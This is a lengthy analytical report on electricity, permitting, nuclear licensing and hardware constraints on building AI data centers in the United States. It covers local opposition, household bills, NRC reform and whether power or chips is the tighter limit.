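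In December 2025 the department suspended work on five offshore wind projects, including a 2.6 GW project off Virginia. Judges allowed construction to resume within weeks. PJM has counted a gigawatt of offshore wind as roughly 0.7 GW of dependable capacity, so the Virginia project alone would add about 1.8 GW to a region already short of supply. PJM loses much less dependable capacity when a gigawatt of solar is blocked.

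On-site solar plants for data centers usually do not need Interior Department approval on private land, but a 2025 law reduced their tax advantages. Solar and wind projects that begin construction after July 4, 2026 must enter service by the end of 2027 to receive the main federal tax credits.

Federal intervention has sometimes preserved supply rather than reducing it. The administration has ordered coal plants in Indiana to stay open (Department of Energy, 2026). Keeping an old plant open can ease a shortage immediately, but the plant may be expensive to run and doesn't relieve a congested transmission line elsewhere.

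Tariffs raise the price of equipment. In 2025 the United States set tariffs of 50 percent on steel and aluminum and extended them to many copper products. Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports supplied about 80 percent of the country's large power transformers that year.

For an AI company, a transformer's delivery date matters more than its price. If tariffs added $2 million to the price of each of seven large transformers, a 1 GW site would cost another $14 million, about the value of the computation lost in an eight-hour delay. Utilities and ordinary customers have less to gain from speed, and higher prices would hurt them more. Tariffs may encourage manufacturers to build American factories, but these take years to open, and until then discouraging imports risks making the transformer shortage worse.

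### Local opposition

Goldman Sachs counted 86 data center projects that developers canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition, according to *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026).

The count shows that opposition can stop projects, but not how much computing capacity the country lost. A canceled 30 MW building counts the same as a delayed 1 GW campus, and a developer may rebuild in the next county. Some projects might also have failed for lack of money or tenants. Martucci cites Goldman's forecast that only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity will come online, but this is also hard to interpret because many plans were speculative from the start.

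Residents object to noise, water use, the loss of farmland and the effect on their electricity bills. Some local governments have responded with moratoria, which suspend new applications while officials write zoning rules. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after protests against a proposed data center. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

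Developers who challenge a moratorium in court often argue that it exceeds local powers or takes the use of their land without compensation. The second argument is difficult to win against a short pause, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. State law can give developers a better case. When Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center in 2025, the developer sued, claiming the township had illegally excluded a legitimate land use. The township settled, and the project went ahead as a campus of more than 1 GW for OpenAI and Oracle.

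Residents also sue. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for Digital Gateway because the county had not given proper public notice. A small procedural mistake can therefore delay a developer by years, and rushing a local approval may slow a project down.

On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Arshad. These places don't represent the whole country, because measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. A survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center is better evidence of national opinion. It found that 61 percent of adults, and 70 percent of those under 30, opposed new data centers in their area.

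Opposition across most of the country makes it harder for developers to move a project elsewhere. It also affects decisions that voters don't make directly, because governors and legislatures appoint many of the officials who approve power lines and electricity rates.

### Whether data centers raise household bills

A new data center can lower or raise other customers' rates. Suppose a utility spends $10 billion a year on its grid and power plants and sells 100 TWh, an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it can supply data centers with another 10 TWh from spare capacity at no added cost, the average falls to 9.1 cents. If serving them requires another $2 billion a year in lines and plants, the average rises to 10.9 cents.

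Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024, states where demand grew more tended to have smaller increases in average electricity prices. Spending on local grids, storm damage, wildfires and natural gas explained more of the increases than demand growth did. But this period ended before most of the recent data center boom, and states with spare capacity could absorb growth more cheaply than regions that have since run short of it.

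In PJM, a small increase in demand can raise the cost of the whole supply once spare capacity runs out. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available at peak times, and the last plant needed sets the price for nearly all of them. In January 2026 PJM's market monitor attributed $23.1 billion, nearly half the total cost of three auctions, to existing and expected data centers.

PJM serves about 67 million people, so the $23.1 billion comes to about $115 per person a year for three years. Households share that cost with businesses and data centers, which also pay capacity charges. The monitor compares the actual auctions with a case without data center growth. Slow construction of power plants also contributed, since meeting the same demand would have cost less if supply had kept up.

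The Cornell study that Arshad describes estimated that data centers raised wholesale prices by nearly 20 percent in California's southern Bay Area in 2025 and by almost 17 percent around Dallas. Wholesale power makes up 30 to 50 percent of a household bill, so a 20 percent increase would add 6 to 10 percent to the bill if utilities passed it on in full. The researchers found that the burden was heaviest for lower-income and rural households.

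In 2024, Virginia's legislative research commission estimated that data center growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household bill at the state's largest utility by 2040. Opponents often cite the $37, which is the top of the forecast range and not a charge that families already pay. The commission found that data centers were covering their share of costs under the rates at the time, but it expected bills to rise because the state would need so much new infrastructure.

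The evidence supports residents' concerns most strongly in places short of capacity, including much of PJM, but it doesn't support blaming data centers for most of the national rise in electricity prices before 2025.

### Turbine pollution in Memphis

xAI's use of gas turbines in Memphis brought a different complaint. The company installed as many as 35 turbines near neighborhoods that already had heavy industry and poor air, and ran some of them before it had an air permit. Local officials had treated the machines as temporary equipment that didn't need one. In July 2025 the county health department approved a permit for 15 turbines.

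Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented local opponents, estimated that all the site's turbines together could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of these gases a year. That estimate of potential emissions assumed heavy use without the best pollution controls, and it does not measure residents' actual exposure.

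Air tests done for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but the tests were brief and left out ozone. University of Tennessee researchers found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide near the site had risen 79 percent since xAI arrived. That figure doesn't measure the change in residents' average exposure, and no study has measured the effect on their health.

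Uncertainty about the harm doesn't excuse xAI for starting without permits in Memphis. A permit requires a company to show its expected emissions and install controls before people breathe the exhaust. Because xAI started without one, residents were left to prove the harm afterward. xAI gained months of computing time, but other developers now face neighbors who have heard about what happened in Memphis.

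### Making data centers pay for upgrades

Some states have changed electricity rates for data centers to protect other customers. In July 2025, Ohio regulators approved rules for new data centers above 25 MW served by the utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, these data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request, even if they use less. A data center that reserved 1 GW and used only 500 MW would pay for 850 MW.

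Requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after the rule change. Some developers may have gone to other states, but many of the missing requests were probably speculative. With fewer weak requests, engineers can spend their time on projects that are likely to open, so a rule meant to protect households may also speed up construction.

Virginia regulators approved a similar arrangement for customers of at least 25 MW, starting in 2027. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted transmission and distribution and 60 percent of their contracted generation. According to Arshad, Delaware went further in August 2026 and joined the states that require data centers to supply their own power.

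FERC's June order is meant to provide similar protection at the regional level through contracts that make large loads bear the risks and costs of their upgrades, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). Minimum payments work well for equipment that serves one site, but they don't fully protect households from higher auction prices, because a data center can pay its whole bill and still raise the price everyone else pays.

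A leading AI company can afford these charges if they bring power sooner. Smaller developers may struggle to provide the financial guarantees. Requiring each site to bring new supply could also slow construction where turbines are scarce, unless sites can open first and accept power cuts until their supply is ready.

### Limiting data centers to slow AI

Some people want slower construction because they think AI itself is developing too quickly. MIRI, which argues that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, favors an international agreement to halt its development and monitor large groups of AI chips. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would impose one until Congress passed safeguards for AI safety, workers and the environment.

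A limit on data centers is easier to monitor than a limit on research, because inspectors can see a gigawatt campus from the air and measure its power use but can't easily detect a better training method. Compute has also driven much of AI's past progress, so supporters expect that limiting it would allow more time for safety research and legislation.

Opponents of a halt to American construction reply that companies would build abroad instead. OpenAI and its partners have already planned a 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi, as part of a campus that could reach 5 GW. If construction moved abroad, the United States could lose influence over how developers build and test their models, and China could narrow the American lead.

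This is a strong argument against relying on county moratoria, which don't apply even in the next county. It is weaker against a national limit, because the United States has most of the world's AI compute and controls exports of the leading chips. The Sanders bill would also restrict exports to countries without similar safeguards. Foreign sites would still need power, permits and construction workers, so they could not immediately replace a large American buildout. An agreement that included China would answer the objection better but would be much harder to reach.

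Construction limits are also imprecise. A moratorium would affect advertising systems and hospital software as well as frontier research. Developers short of capacity could keep their largest training runs going by serving fewer customers or by replacing old chips at existing sites with more efficient ones.

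## Whether nuclear regulation is what holds back nuclear power for AI

Many supporters of nuclear energy believe that the United States could power AI with reactors if its regulator let companies build them. They have a good case. American reactors operate more than 90 percent of the time, in any weather, which suits a data center that runs day and night. A 1 GW plant fits on about a square mile, while a solar farm producing as much energy in a year would cover around 30.

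American utilities also used to build reactors quickly. In the late 1960s some took about four years, but many that opened in the 1980s had taken more than ten. According to Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, companies completed 133 civilian reactors that the country authorized between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorized since have entered service. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, opened in 1975.

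Reformers think the NRC caused much of this decline. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC imposed new requirements on plants already under construction, and builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans. If a company spends $10 billion on a plant at a steady rate and borrows at 7 percent, interest adds about $1.9 billion over five years of construction and $4.3 billion over ten.

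Reformers also object to a rule that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are below the legal limit. What is reasonable depends partly on what a plant can afford. If nuclear power became cheaper, regulators could therefore ask for more protection, and the savings would disappear.

### How a reactor gets its licenses

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, plans to build a 300 MW reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. It would be the country's first commercial small modular reactor, a type small enough that factories can build much of it.

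A developer can ask the NRC to approve a site before choosing a reactor. This early site permit settles most questions about earthquakes, flooding and nearby population. TVA applied for one in 2016 and received it in 2019.

A reactor designer can also have a design certified, so that later applicants don't have to defend it again. NuScale, another small-reactor company, applied at the end of 2016 and received certification in January 2023. The company said it had spent more than $500 million preparing the application, although that included engineering it would have needed anyway. TVA skipped this step, so the NRC reviewed the Clinch River design as part of the application to build the plant.

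The NRC began reviewing that application in July 2025. Its staff finished the safety evaluation in June 2026, the agency held a public hearing in August, and it issued the construction permit in September, 14 months after the review began, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). TVA still needs a separate operating license before it can load fuel. Developers can instead apply for a combined license, which covers construction and operation but requires a more complete design at the start.

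Environmental review happens alongside the safety review. For Long Mott, a four-reactor plant in Texas, the NRC wrote an environmental assessment instead of a full impact statement and finished it in May 2026. The NRC issued the construction permit in November, on an 18-month schedule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026).

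The NRC has had to hold a licensing hearing for every new reactor, even if nobody objected. Opponents can also get a contested hearing if they raise a specific objection that the agency's judges accept. Contested hearings often took years.

Applicants pay for the NRC's time because Congress requires the agency to recover nearly all of its budget through fees. The standard rate in 2025 was $318 an hour, so a 100,000-hour review would cost about $32 million. That is a lot for a start-up but a very small share of the billions a plant costs. Applicants spend more on the engineering and paperwork needed to answer the NRC's questions.

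### What has changed since 2024

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties in 2024. The act cut hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants, to $148 starting in October 2025, and set faster review schedules for some reactors at existing nuclear sites. It also told the NRC to add to its mission statement that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

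Executive Order 14300 went much further. It required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations by November 23, 2026. In March 2026 the agency said it was on target to meet that deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026), but by September it planned to finish the most important rewrites in early 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

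| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Part 53, for advanced reactors | Final, March 2026 |
| More flexible mandatory hearings | Final, April 2026 |
| Use of data from government demonstration reactors | Final, October 2026 |
| Faster contested hearings | Final, October 2026 |
| Narrower role for the independent safety committee | Direct final rule, announced November 2026 |
| Microreactors (Part 57) | Proposed in May; final version planned for January 2027 |
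| Licensing overhaul, radiation protection and environmental review | Proposed in July; final versions planned for February 2027 |
| Further changes to licensing and oversight | Proposed in September; final version planned for March 2027 |

The NRC wrote most of its older rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Companies that cool their reactors with molten salt or helium have had to request exemptions from requirements that make no sense for their designs. Part 53 instead sets safety goals that any type of reactor can meet. Congress ordered it in 2019, and the NRC finished it almost two years before the legal deadline, according to NRC (2026).

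The October rule on demonstration data lets a company cite tests that the Energy Department or the military has overseen. The company must still explain any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one, including in the site and its hazards (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). An NRC official said the time saved would depend heavily on how much the test project had covered (ANS, *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD*).

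The new hearing rule should save time more predictably. Contested hearings will begin once the judges accept an objection, while the staff are still reviewing the application. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the NRC expects most cases to take about a year.

Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the July overhaul, which combines 17 sets of changes in 553 pages. A developer could start building parts of a plant that don't affect safety once the NRC accepted its application for review. Site permits would no longer expire, and a license to manufacture a factory-built reactor could last 40 years instead of 15. Builders could also change a certified design more easily during construction.

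The September proposal would remove more requirements that the NRC considers outdated and give existing plants and new applicants more choice in how they demonstrate safety. Congress has also acted again, with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026, which includes four nuclear bills, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Summary of the Nuclear Bills*.

The NRC issued the Clinch River and Long Mott permits before most of these changes could have affected them. Both projects used the agency's old two-step process, which suggests that firm deadlines and better management can speed up a review even without new regulations. The 14-month figure for Clinch River somewhat overstates the agency's speed, because TVA had already spent more than three years getting its site approved.

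### What the pilot reactors have achieved

Under a separate executive order from May 2025, the Energy Department can authorize test reactors without going through the NRC. It chose 11 projects that August. The goal was for at least three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, by July 4, 2026.

A reactor built by the start-up Antares was the first to succeed, on June 4, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Reactors from Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics followed within about a month. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reports that Oklo had started a fifth by early August.

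Antares was founded in 2023, so reformers can fairly cite it as proof that a small company can build a reactor quickly under lighter rules. However, its test was "zero-power", meaning the chain reaction was too weak to produce useful heat. Antares (2026) expected to generate its first electricity about a year later. Its chief executive called criticality "a stepping stone" and planned to deliver commercial units in 2028, according to ANS's *Antares achieves zero-power criticality at INL* (2026).

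These reactors are also small. Aalo, which designs its plants for data centers, plans to sell them in 50 MW units. A 1 GW site would need 20 units, plus spares to cover maintenance, and Aalo would have to build a factory before it could supply that many.

### Time spent on licensing and on building

The newest large American reactors are Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which together produce about 2.2 GW.

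| Stage | Vogtle 3 | Clinch River |
|---|---|---|
| Site permit | 3 years (2006–2009) | 3.5 years (2016–2019) |
| License or permit to build | 4 years (2008–2012) | 14 months (2025–2026) |
| From that approval to commercial operation | 11.5 years (2012–2023) | 6 to 7 years, as planned |

Vogtle's overlapping site and license reviews took five and a half years in all, about a third of the 17 years from the first application to commercial operation. When the NRC issued the license in 2012, the owners expected Unit 3 to open in 2016. It opened seven years late, and the two reactors cost about $35 billion including financing, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion.

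Most of that delay came from construction. Work began before engineers had finished the detailed design. Prefabricated sections arrived late or with defects, few of the workers had built a reactor before, and Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, went bankrupt in 2017.

Regulation did add delays after the license was issued. In 2012 the steel bars in the foundation of Vogtle Unit 3 didn't match the certified design, and the builders had to wait for the NRC to approve an amendment before pouring concrete. The agency now says some of the design changes it reviewed at Vogtle may not have mattered for safety. The July overhaul would let builders make more such changes without special permission, which could save more time than a shorter initial review.

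The NRC's other licenses are stronger evidence against blaming licensing. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed 14 large reactors, but only the two at Vogtle were completed. Builders abandoned two in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion, and never started the other ten. Natural gas was cheap, electricity demand was flat, and Vogtle's troubles frightened investors. Licensing was not what stopped these 12 reactors, which would have had more than 10 GW of capacity.

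Reformers can answer that a license for an expensive design isn't worth much, and that regulation helped make the designs expensive. Whether they are right depends on why reactors became so expensive.

### Why American reactors became expensive

A 2020 MIT study of five decades of American nuclear costs, led by Philip Eash-Gates and Jessika Trancik, found that later plants of a standard design tended to cost more than the first, the opposite of what happens in most industries. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" expenses such as engineering services and supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings, which keep radiation from escaping, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had assumed.

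Low productivity is hard to separate from regulation, though. If an inspector stops a job, a crew may stand idle, and the lost hours appear in the data as poor productivity. The NRC's quality assurance rules also require extensive records for safety equipment, which discourages ordinary manufacturers from supplying it. Regulation may therefore account for more of the cost than a study can attribute to it directly.

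One-off projects are also expensive because less experience carries over from one to the next. American utilities ordered many different designs, and each plant had its own engineers and contractors. After the orders stopped, experienced workers retired and suppliers closed. The Vogtle team had to relearn much of the work, and afterward the country had no other reactors under construction where the team's experience could be used.

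In South Korea, one state-owned utility built a few standard designs repeatedly, with largely the same suppliers, and its reported costs fell over several decades. Critics distrust those figures because they come from the industry. The Korean program also had serious lapses in oversight. In 2012 and 2013, investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts, and several reactors had to shut down. Repetition hasn't kept every project on time either. Shin Hanul 1, a recent reactor, took ten years to build.

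China typically builds a reactor in five to seven years, at perhaps a fifth of Vogtle's cost per kilowatt. It has cheaper labor, state financing and dozens of reactors under construction. But Sanmen 1, its first reactor of the Westinghouse design used at Vogtle, took more than nine years from first concrete to commercial operation, compared with a little over ten for Vogtle 3. Two countries with very different regulators took about the same time to build the unfamiliar design, which suggests that its novelty caused much of the delay.

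Early small reactors are also expensive in Canada, where the NRC has no role. Ontario is building the reactor design planned for Clinch River at its Darlington site and expects four units to cost C$20.9 billion, or about US$12,500 per kilowatt, compared with about US$16,000 per kilowatt for Vogtle. Canada's regulator took two and a half years to license the first unit, twice as long as the NRC took for the Clinch River permit. Small reactors may become cheaper as more are built.

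A gigawatt of nuclear capacity as expensive as Vogtle's would cost about $16 billion, roughly the value of the computing that a 1 GW data center loses in a year of waiting for power. A rich developer could afford even Vogtle's cost if the plant opened on time.

### An application filed in 2027

Suppose a company files a complete application in January 2027. The table compares a four-year review, like the one for Vogtle's license, with the 18 months that the executive order allows.

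| Review | Construction | First power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 11.5 years, as at Vogtle 3 | mid-2042 |
| 18 months | 11.5 years | early 2040 |
| 4 years | 5 years | early 2036 |
| 18 months | 5 years | mid-2033 |
| none | 4 years | early 2031 |

The faster review saves two and a half years, while cutting construction from Vogtle's 11.5 years to five would save six and a half. Even if the NRC approved the plant on the day it received the application, a four-year build would produce no power before 2031. Japan built reactors in about four years in the 1990s, but it had experienced crews and suppliers that the United States does not have today.

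The 2033 date depends on the operating license being ready when construction ends and on nobody winning a lengthy court case. It also excludes the time to prepare the application, usually at least a year. A developer could save some time by starting early on parts that don't affect safety. TerraPower did this in Kemmerer, Wyoming, where it began work in 2024, before it received a construction permit in 2026.

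Fuel could cause further delay. TerraPower's reactor and the ones planned for Long Mott need uranium enriched well beyond what ordinary plants use, and for years Russia was the only commercial supplier. TerraPower postponed its opening by at least two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Clinch River reactor avoids this problem because it uses ordinary fuel.

### Restarts, uprates and purchase contracts

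A closed reactor can return to service much sooner than a new one can open, because most of the plant already exists. Three restarts are planned or under way in the United States.

| Plant | Capacity | Buyer | Planned restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 800 MW | Rural electricity cooperatives | Originally 2025 |
| Crane (formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1), Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Microsoft, for 20 years | 2027 |
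| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | Mainly Google, for 25 years | 2029 |

The closed reactors being brought back, including Palisades and Crane, would together supply about 2.25 GW, as much as the two new reactors at Vogtle. The NRC had never approved restarting a closed reactor before Palisades, so regulation mattered there, but the plant also needed extensive repairs to its steam generators. Few other closed reactors are intact enough to restart. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident happened in the unit next to Crane.

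Owners can also raise the output of working reactors, a change called an uprate. More precise instruments allow an increase of up to 2 percent, while larger pumps and turbines can allow as much as 20 percent. The Trump administration wants 5 GW of uprates by 2030, about 5 percent of the country's nuclear capacity. Nuclear News reports that the Energy Department launched a program called UPRISE in March 2026 to encourage them. The NRC must approve each uprate, so faster reviews would help. But the owner still has to order the equipment and install it while the reactor is shut down, and most reactors stop to refuel only every 18 to 24 months.

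Many of the technology companies' nuclear deals add no power in the short term. Amazon has contracted for up to 1.9 GW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, and Meta for 1.1 GW from the Clinton plant in Illinois, but both plants were already running. If a data center takes electricity that other customers used to buy, those customers must get theirs from somewhere else. Such a contract helps the grid if it pays to increase a plant's capacity or keeps open a plant that would have closed, as Clinton might have when its state subsidy ended in 2027.

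Other contracts support reactors that don't exist yet. Google has agreed to buy 500 MW from Kairos Power's reactors by 2035, and Amazon and X-energy aim for more than 5 GW by 2039. Orders like these could let suppliers build the same design repeatedly, which American utilities rarely did. X-energy will gain its first experience at Long Mott, but that plant will mainly supply steam to a Dow chemical complex and send only spare electricity to the grid.

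License renewals let existing reactors keep running but don't add supply. In the year to May 2026, the NRC renewed the licenses of 18 reactors, with a combined capacity of almost 17 GW, for another 20 years each.

### Safety and the NRC's independence

Critics fear that the NRC is being pushed to approve reactors rather than judge them. Until 1975 a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up because those jobs conflicted. The demonstration-data rule brings the two jobs closer together again, because the NRC will now rely on safety tests of reactors that the Energy Department is promoting. Under the executive order, the NRC should not reexamine risks that the department has already addressed.

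The White House also now has more control over the agency. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause. White House officials now review NRC rules before publication, for an average of 70 days, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

Some of the proposals also reduce specific protections. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the draft security rule was meant "simply to save reactor owners money". According to the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that could severely damage a reactor and release more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident.

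The NRC replies that the new rules leave its basic safety standard in place and that it will still evaluate each commercial plant independently. It proposes to drop the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its radiation rules but keep the existing dose limits (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026). Officials argue that the phrase led plants to spend heavily on reducing doses that were already very low. Greg Halnon, chairman of the independent safety committee, has publicly supported narrowing its reviews to new designs and important safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

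These replies are convincing for changes that affect only the schedule, such as starting hearings earlier, but weaker for the demonstration reactors. A reactor that has run at full power keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and failure to remove that heat caused the meltdowns at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. A zero-power test produces almost none of this heat, so it can confirm the physics of the chain reaction but not that the cooling works. The NRC would need data from high-power tests before it could safely skip its review of the cooling.

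A loss of public trust could also slow nuclear construction. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports faster and more consistent licensing but warns against damaging public confidence in the NRC's independence. After Three Mile Island, new requirements delayed plants across the country, including those with different designs. An accident at a hastily licensed reactor could cause similar delays, far longer than the months saved in licensing.

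### What reform could add before and after 2030

Before 2030, nearly all additional nuclear power will come from existing plants. The three restarts would add 2.25 GW if they all succeed. Uprates might add another 1 to 3 GW, short of the administration's 5 GW target, because owners have little time to order and install equipment. The pilot companies could contribute tens of megawatts. American AI data centers had about 22 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 and could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade, so the added nuclear power would cover only a small part of that growth even if AI companies got all of it.

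Licensing reform will matter more in the 2030s. The administration wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030. If builders met that goal and each reactor took seven years to build, the ten would add about 11 GW by 2037. Faster licensing would help most if companies ordered the same design many times, because the NRC could review later plants quickly instead of examining each design from the beginning, and crews and suppliers would gain experience building it.

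The NRC estimates that its July overhaul could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). That is about 5 percent of what Vogtle's two new reactors cost. Congress could probably speed up construction more by sharing the risk of cost overruns on the first few plants of a standard design, since fear of overruns like Vogtle's still discourages utilities from ordering reactors.

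## Whether power, chips or money is the tightest limit

New reactors will come too late to give AI companies much electricity this decade. That matters a great deal if electricity is their main limit, but much less if chips or money is.

CSIS calls electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Its main reason is that the largest cloud companies can't get enough power for the chips they already own, so developers treat access to advanced chips as a secondary concern. Anthropic warned in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and that the country's energy system wasn't equipped for such growth. Growing from about 22 GW at the end of 2025 to 50 GW three years later would take an increase of only 31 percent a year, so the forecast now looks modest.

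CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* proposes a rule that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by improvements in efficiency. But power multiplied by efficiency is the amount of computation, so the rule would hold even in a country with surplus electricity.

Mills reports that Jason Tofsky, who runs digital infrastructure investment banking at Goldman Sachs, calls power "probably the forever bottleneck". Goldman's evidence includes 2,600 GW of power projects waiting for grid connections, but that total has since fallen by about a quarter. "Forever" is also hard to defend because manufacturers can build more turbine and transformer factories if they expect demand to last.

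By contrast, four researchers at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky is optimistic because energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can pay for chips can probably pay for power. Bengio and colleagues also expect that energy won't stop the growth of training compute before about 2030.

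CSIS describes the waits for power that developers faced in 2025, while Bengio and colleagues ask whether growth can continue for several more years. Both can be right if the power arrives, but late. The harder disagreement is over whether companies can use their money to shorten the wait.

### Electricity's share of the cost of computing

Epoch AI estimates that a site needs about 1.75 kilowatts at peak for each H100, two and a half times the chip's rated power. The table compares the cost of that electricity with the $2.40 an hour that an H100 rented for in May 2025.

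| Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity per chip-hour | Share of rental price |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | 10.5 cents | 4% |
| 10 cents | 17.5 cents | 7% |
| 30 cents | 52.5 cents | 22% |

Servers rarely draw their peak power for long, so the true shares are somewhat lower. Paying 30 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 10 would add 35 cents to the cost of a chip-hour, or 15 percent of the rental price. That would hurt a cloud company with thin margins, but few developers would leave chips idle to avoid the extra cost.

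The case is stronger for newer chips. The Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn reported in October 2026 that Nvidia's B200 rented for $6.01 an hour, up from $4.29 in January. A B200 is rated at about 1,000 watts, so a site needs roughly 2.5 kilowatts for each one. The $1.72 increase in rent would cover a 69-cent rise in the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity, about seven times the full price many industrial customers pay.

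A private power plant is affordable too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the full cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. An on-site gas plant to supply that gigawatt costs about $5 billion.

The optimists are therefore right that the price of electricity isn't what limits AI, but buyers willing to pay a high price may still not get enough power in time.

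### What a higher price can't buy

An AI company that offers twice the usual price for a gas turbine may get another buyer's place in the queue, but the factory makes no more turbines that year. Having more money therefore helps one company much more than it helps the industry. xAI started quickly by using gas turbines, but that doesn't mean a hundred companies could have done the same at once.

Permits are even harder to speed up with money. A company can hire better lawyers or offer a town more tax revenue, but the regulator still has to give public notice.

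Higher prices bring some extra supply, including from old power plants. The United States had 188 GW of coal capacity at the end of 2024, and in 2023 analysts expected 70 to 100 GW of it to retire by 2035. CSIS reports that utilities have since delayed many closures. A region must replace a closed coal plant's capacity before it can serve new customers, so delaying the closure lets new plants supply data centers instead. This gains a few years at most, since about 70 percent of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old.

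Companies are also bidding for workers. Bryant reports that top electricians earn $750,000, and Amazon is paying for housing in West Texas so construction crews can live beside a project for two or three years. These offers mostly draw workers from other projects.

Much of what people call a power shortage is a shortage of finished data centers. Elon Musk made this point in an August 2026 post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026). He said developers also had to install transformers, wiring, cooling and networks, which was harder than finding power. Bryant cites the market research firm Currence, which found that developers hadn't started construction on half of the large data center projects announced for 2026. Companies that have never built a data center account for almost half of planned US capacity. More power plants wouldn't help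 a project whose developer hasn't finished the building.

### Chips waiting for power

If power is the tighter limit, some companies should have chips they can't switch on. Satya Nadella said in late 2025 that Microsoft had such chips, and Amazon appeared to be in a similar position a year later.

TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal Amazon emails that Business Insider had seen. Amazon expected to receive $5 billion worth of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion worth a month after that. Some of its US sites didn't have enough power to run them, so Amazon put racks in warehouses. According to SecurityDog's *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (2026), a company spokesperson said storing racks near the sites was normal practice and denied that Amazon lacked an overall plan for installing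 them.

The August deliveries were small relative to Amazon's capacity, despite their dollar value. If a rack costs about $4 million and draws 140 kilowatts, they came to 1,250 racks and 175 MW, just over 1 percent of the 13.9 GW of data centers that Amazon operates by Cleanview's count. The emails don't show what share of the racks went into storage or how long they stayed there.

The same emails suggest that chips are scarce. Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data center. SecurityDog explains that Amazon now pays for them earlier because another buyer might otherwise get them. If Amazon could get chips whenever a building was ready, it would have little reason to store them.

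Some idle chips are also normal in a fast-growing industry. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. If the number of chips sold to date triples every year, a three-month delay leaves about a quarter of them waiting to be installed at any time, and a one-month delay about 9 percent.

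This makes one of Musk's claims less alarming. He said that about 15 GW of the AI compute made in 2027 could not be turned on that year. If manufacturers made 40 GW of chips at a steady rate during 2027, an ordinary three-month delay would leave 10 GW of them unused at the end of the year. Musk also has a commercial interest in the shortage, because SpaceX rents out working data centers and wants to put chips in orbit.

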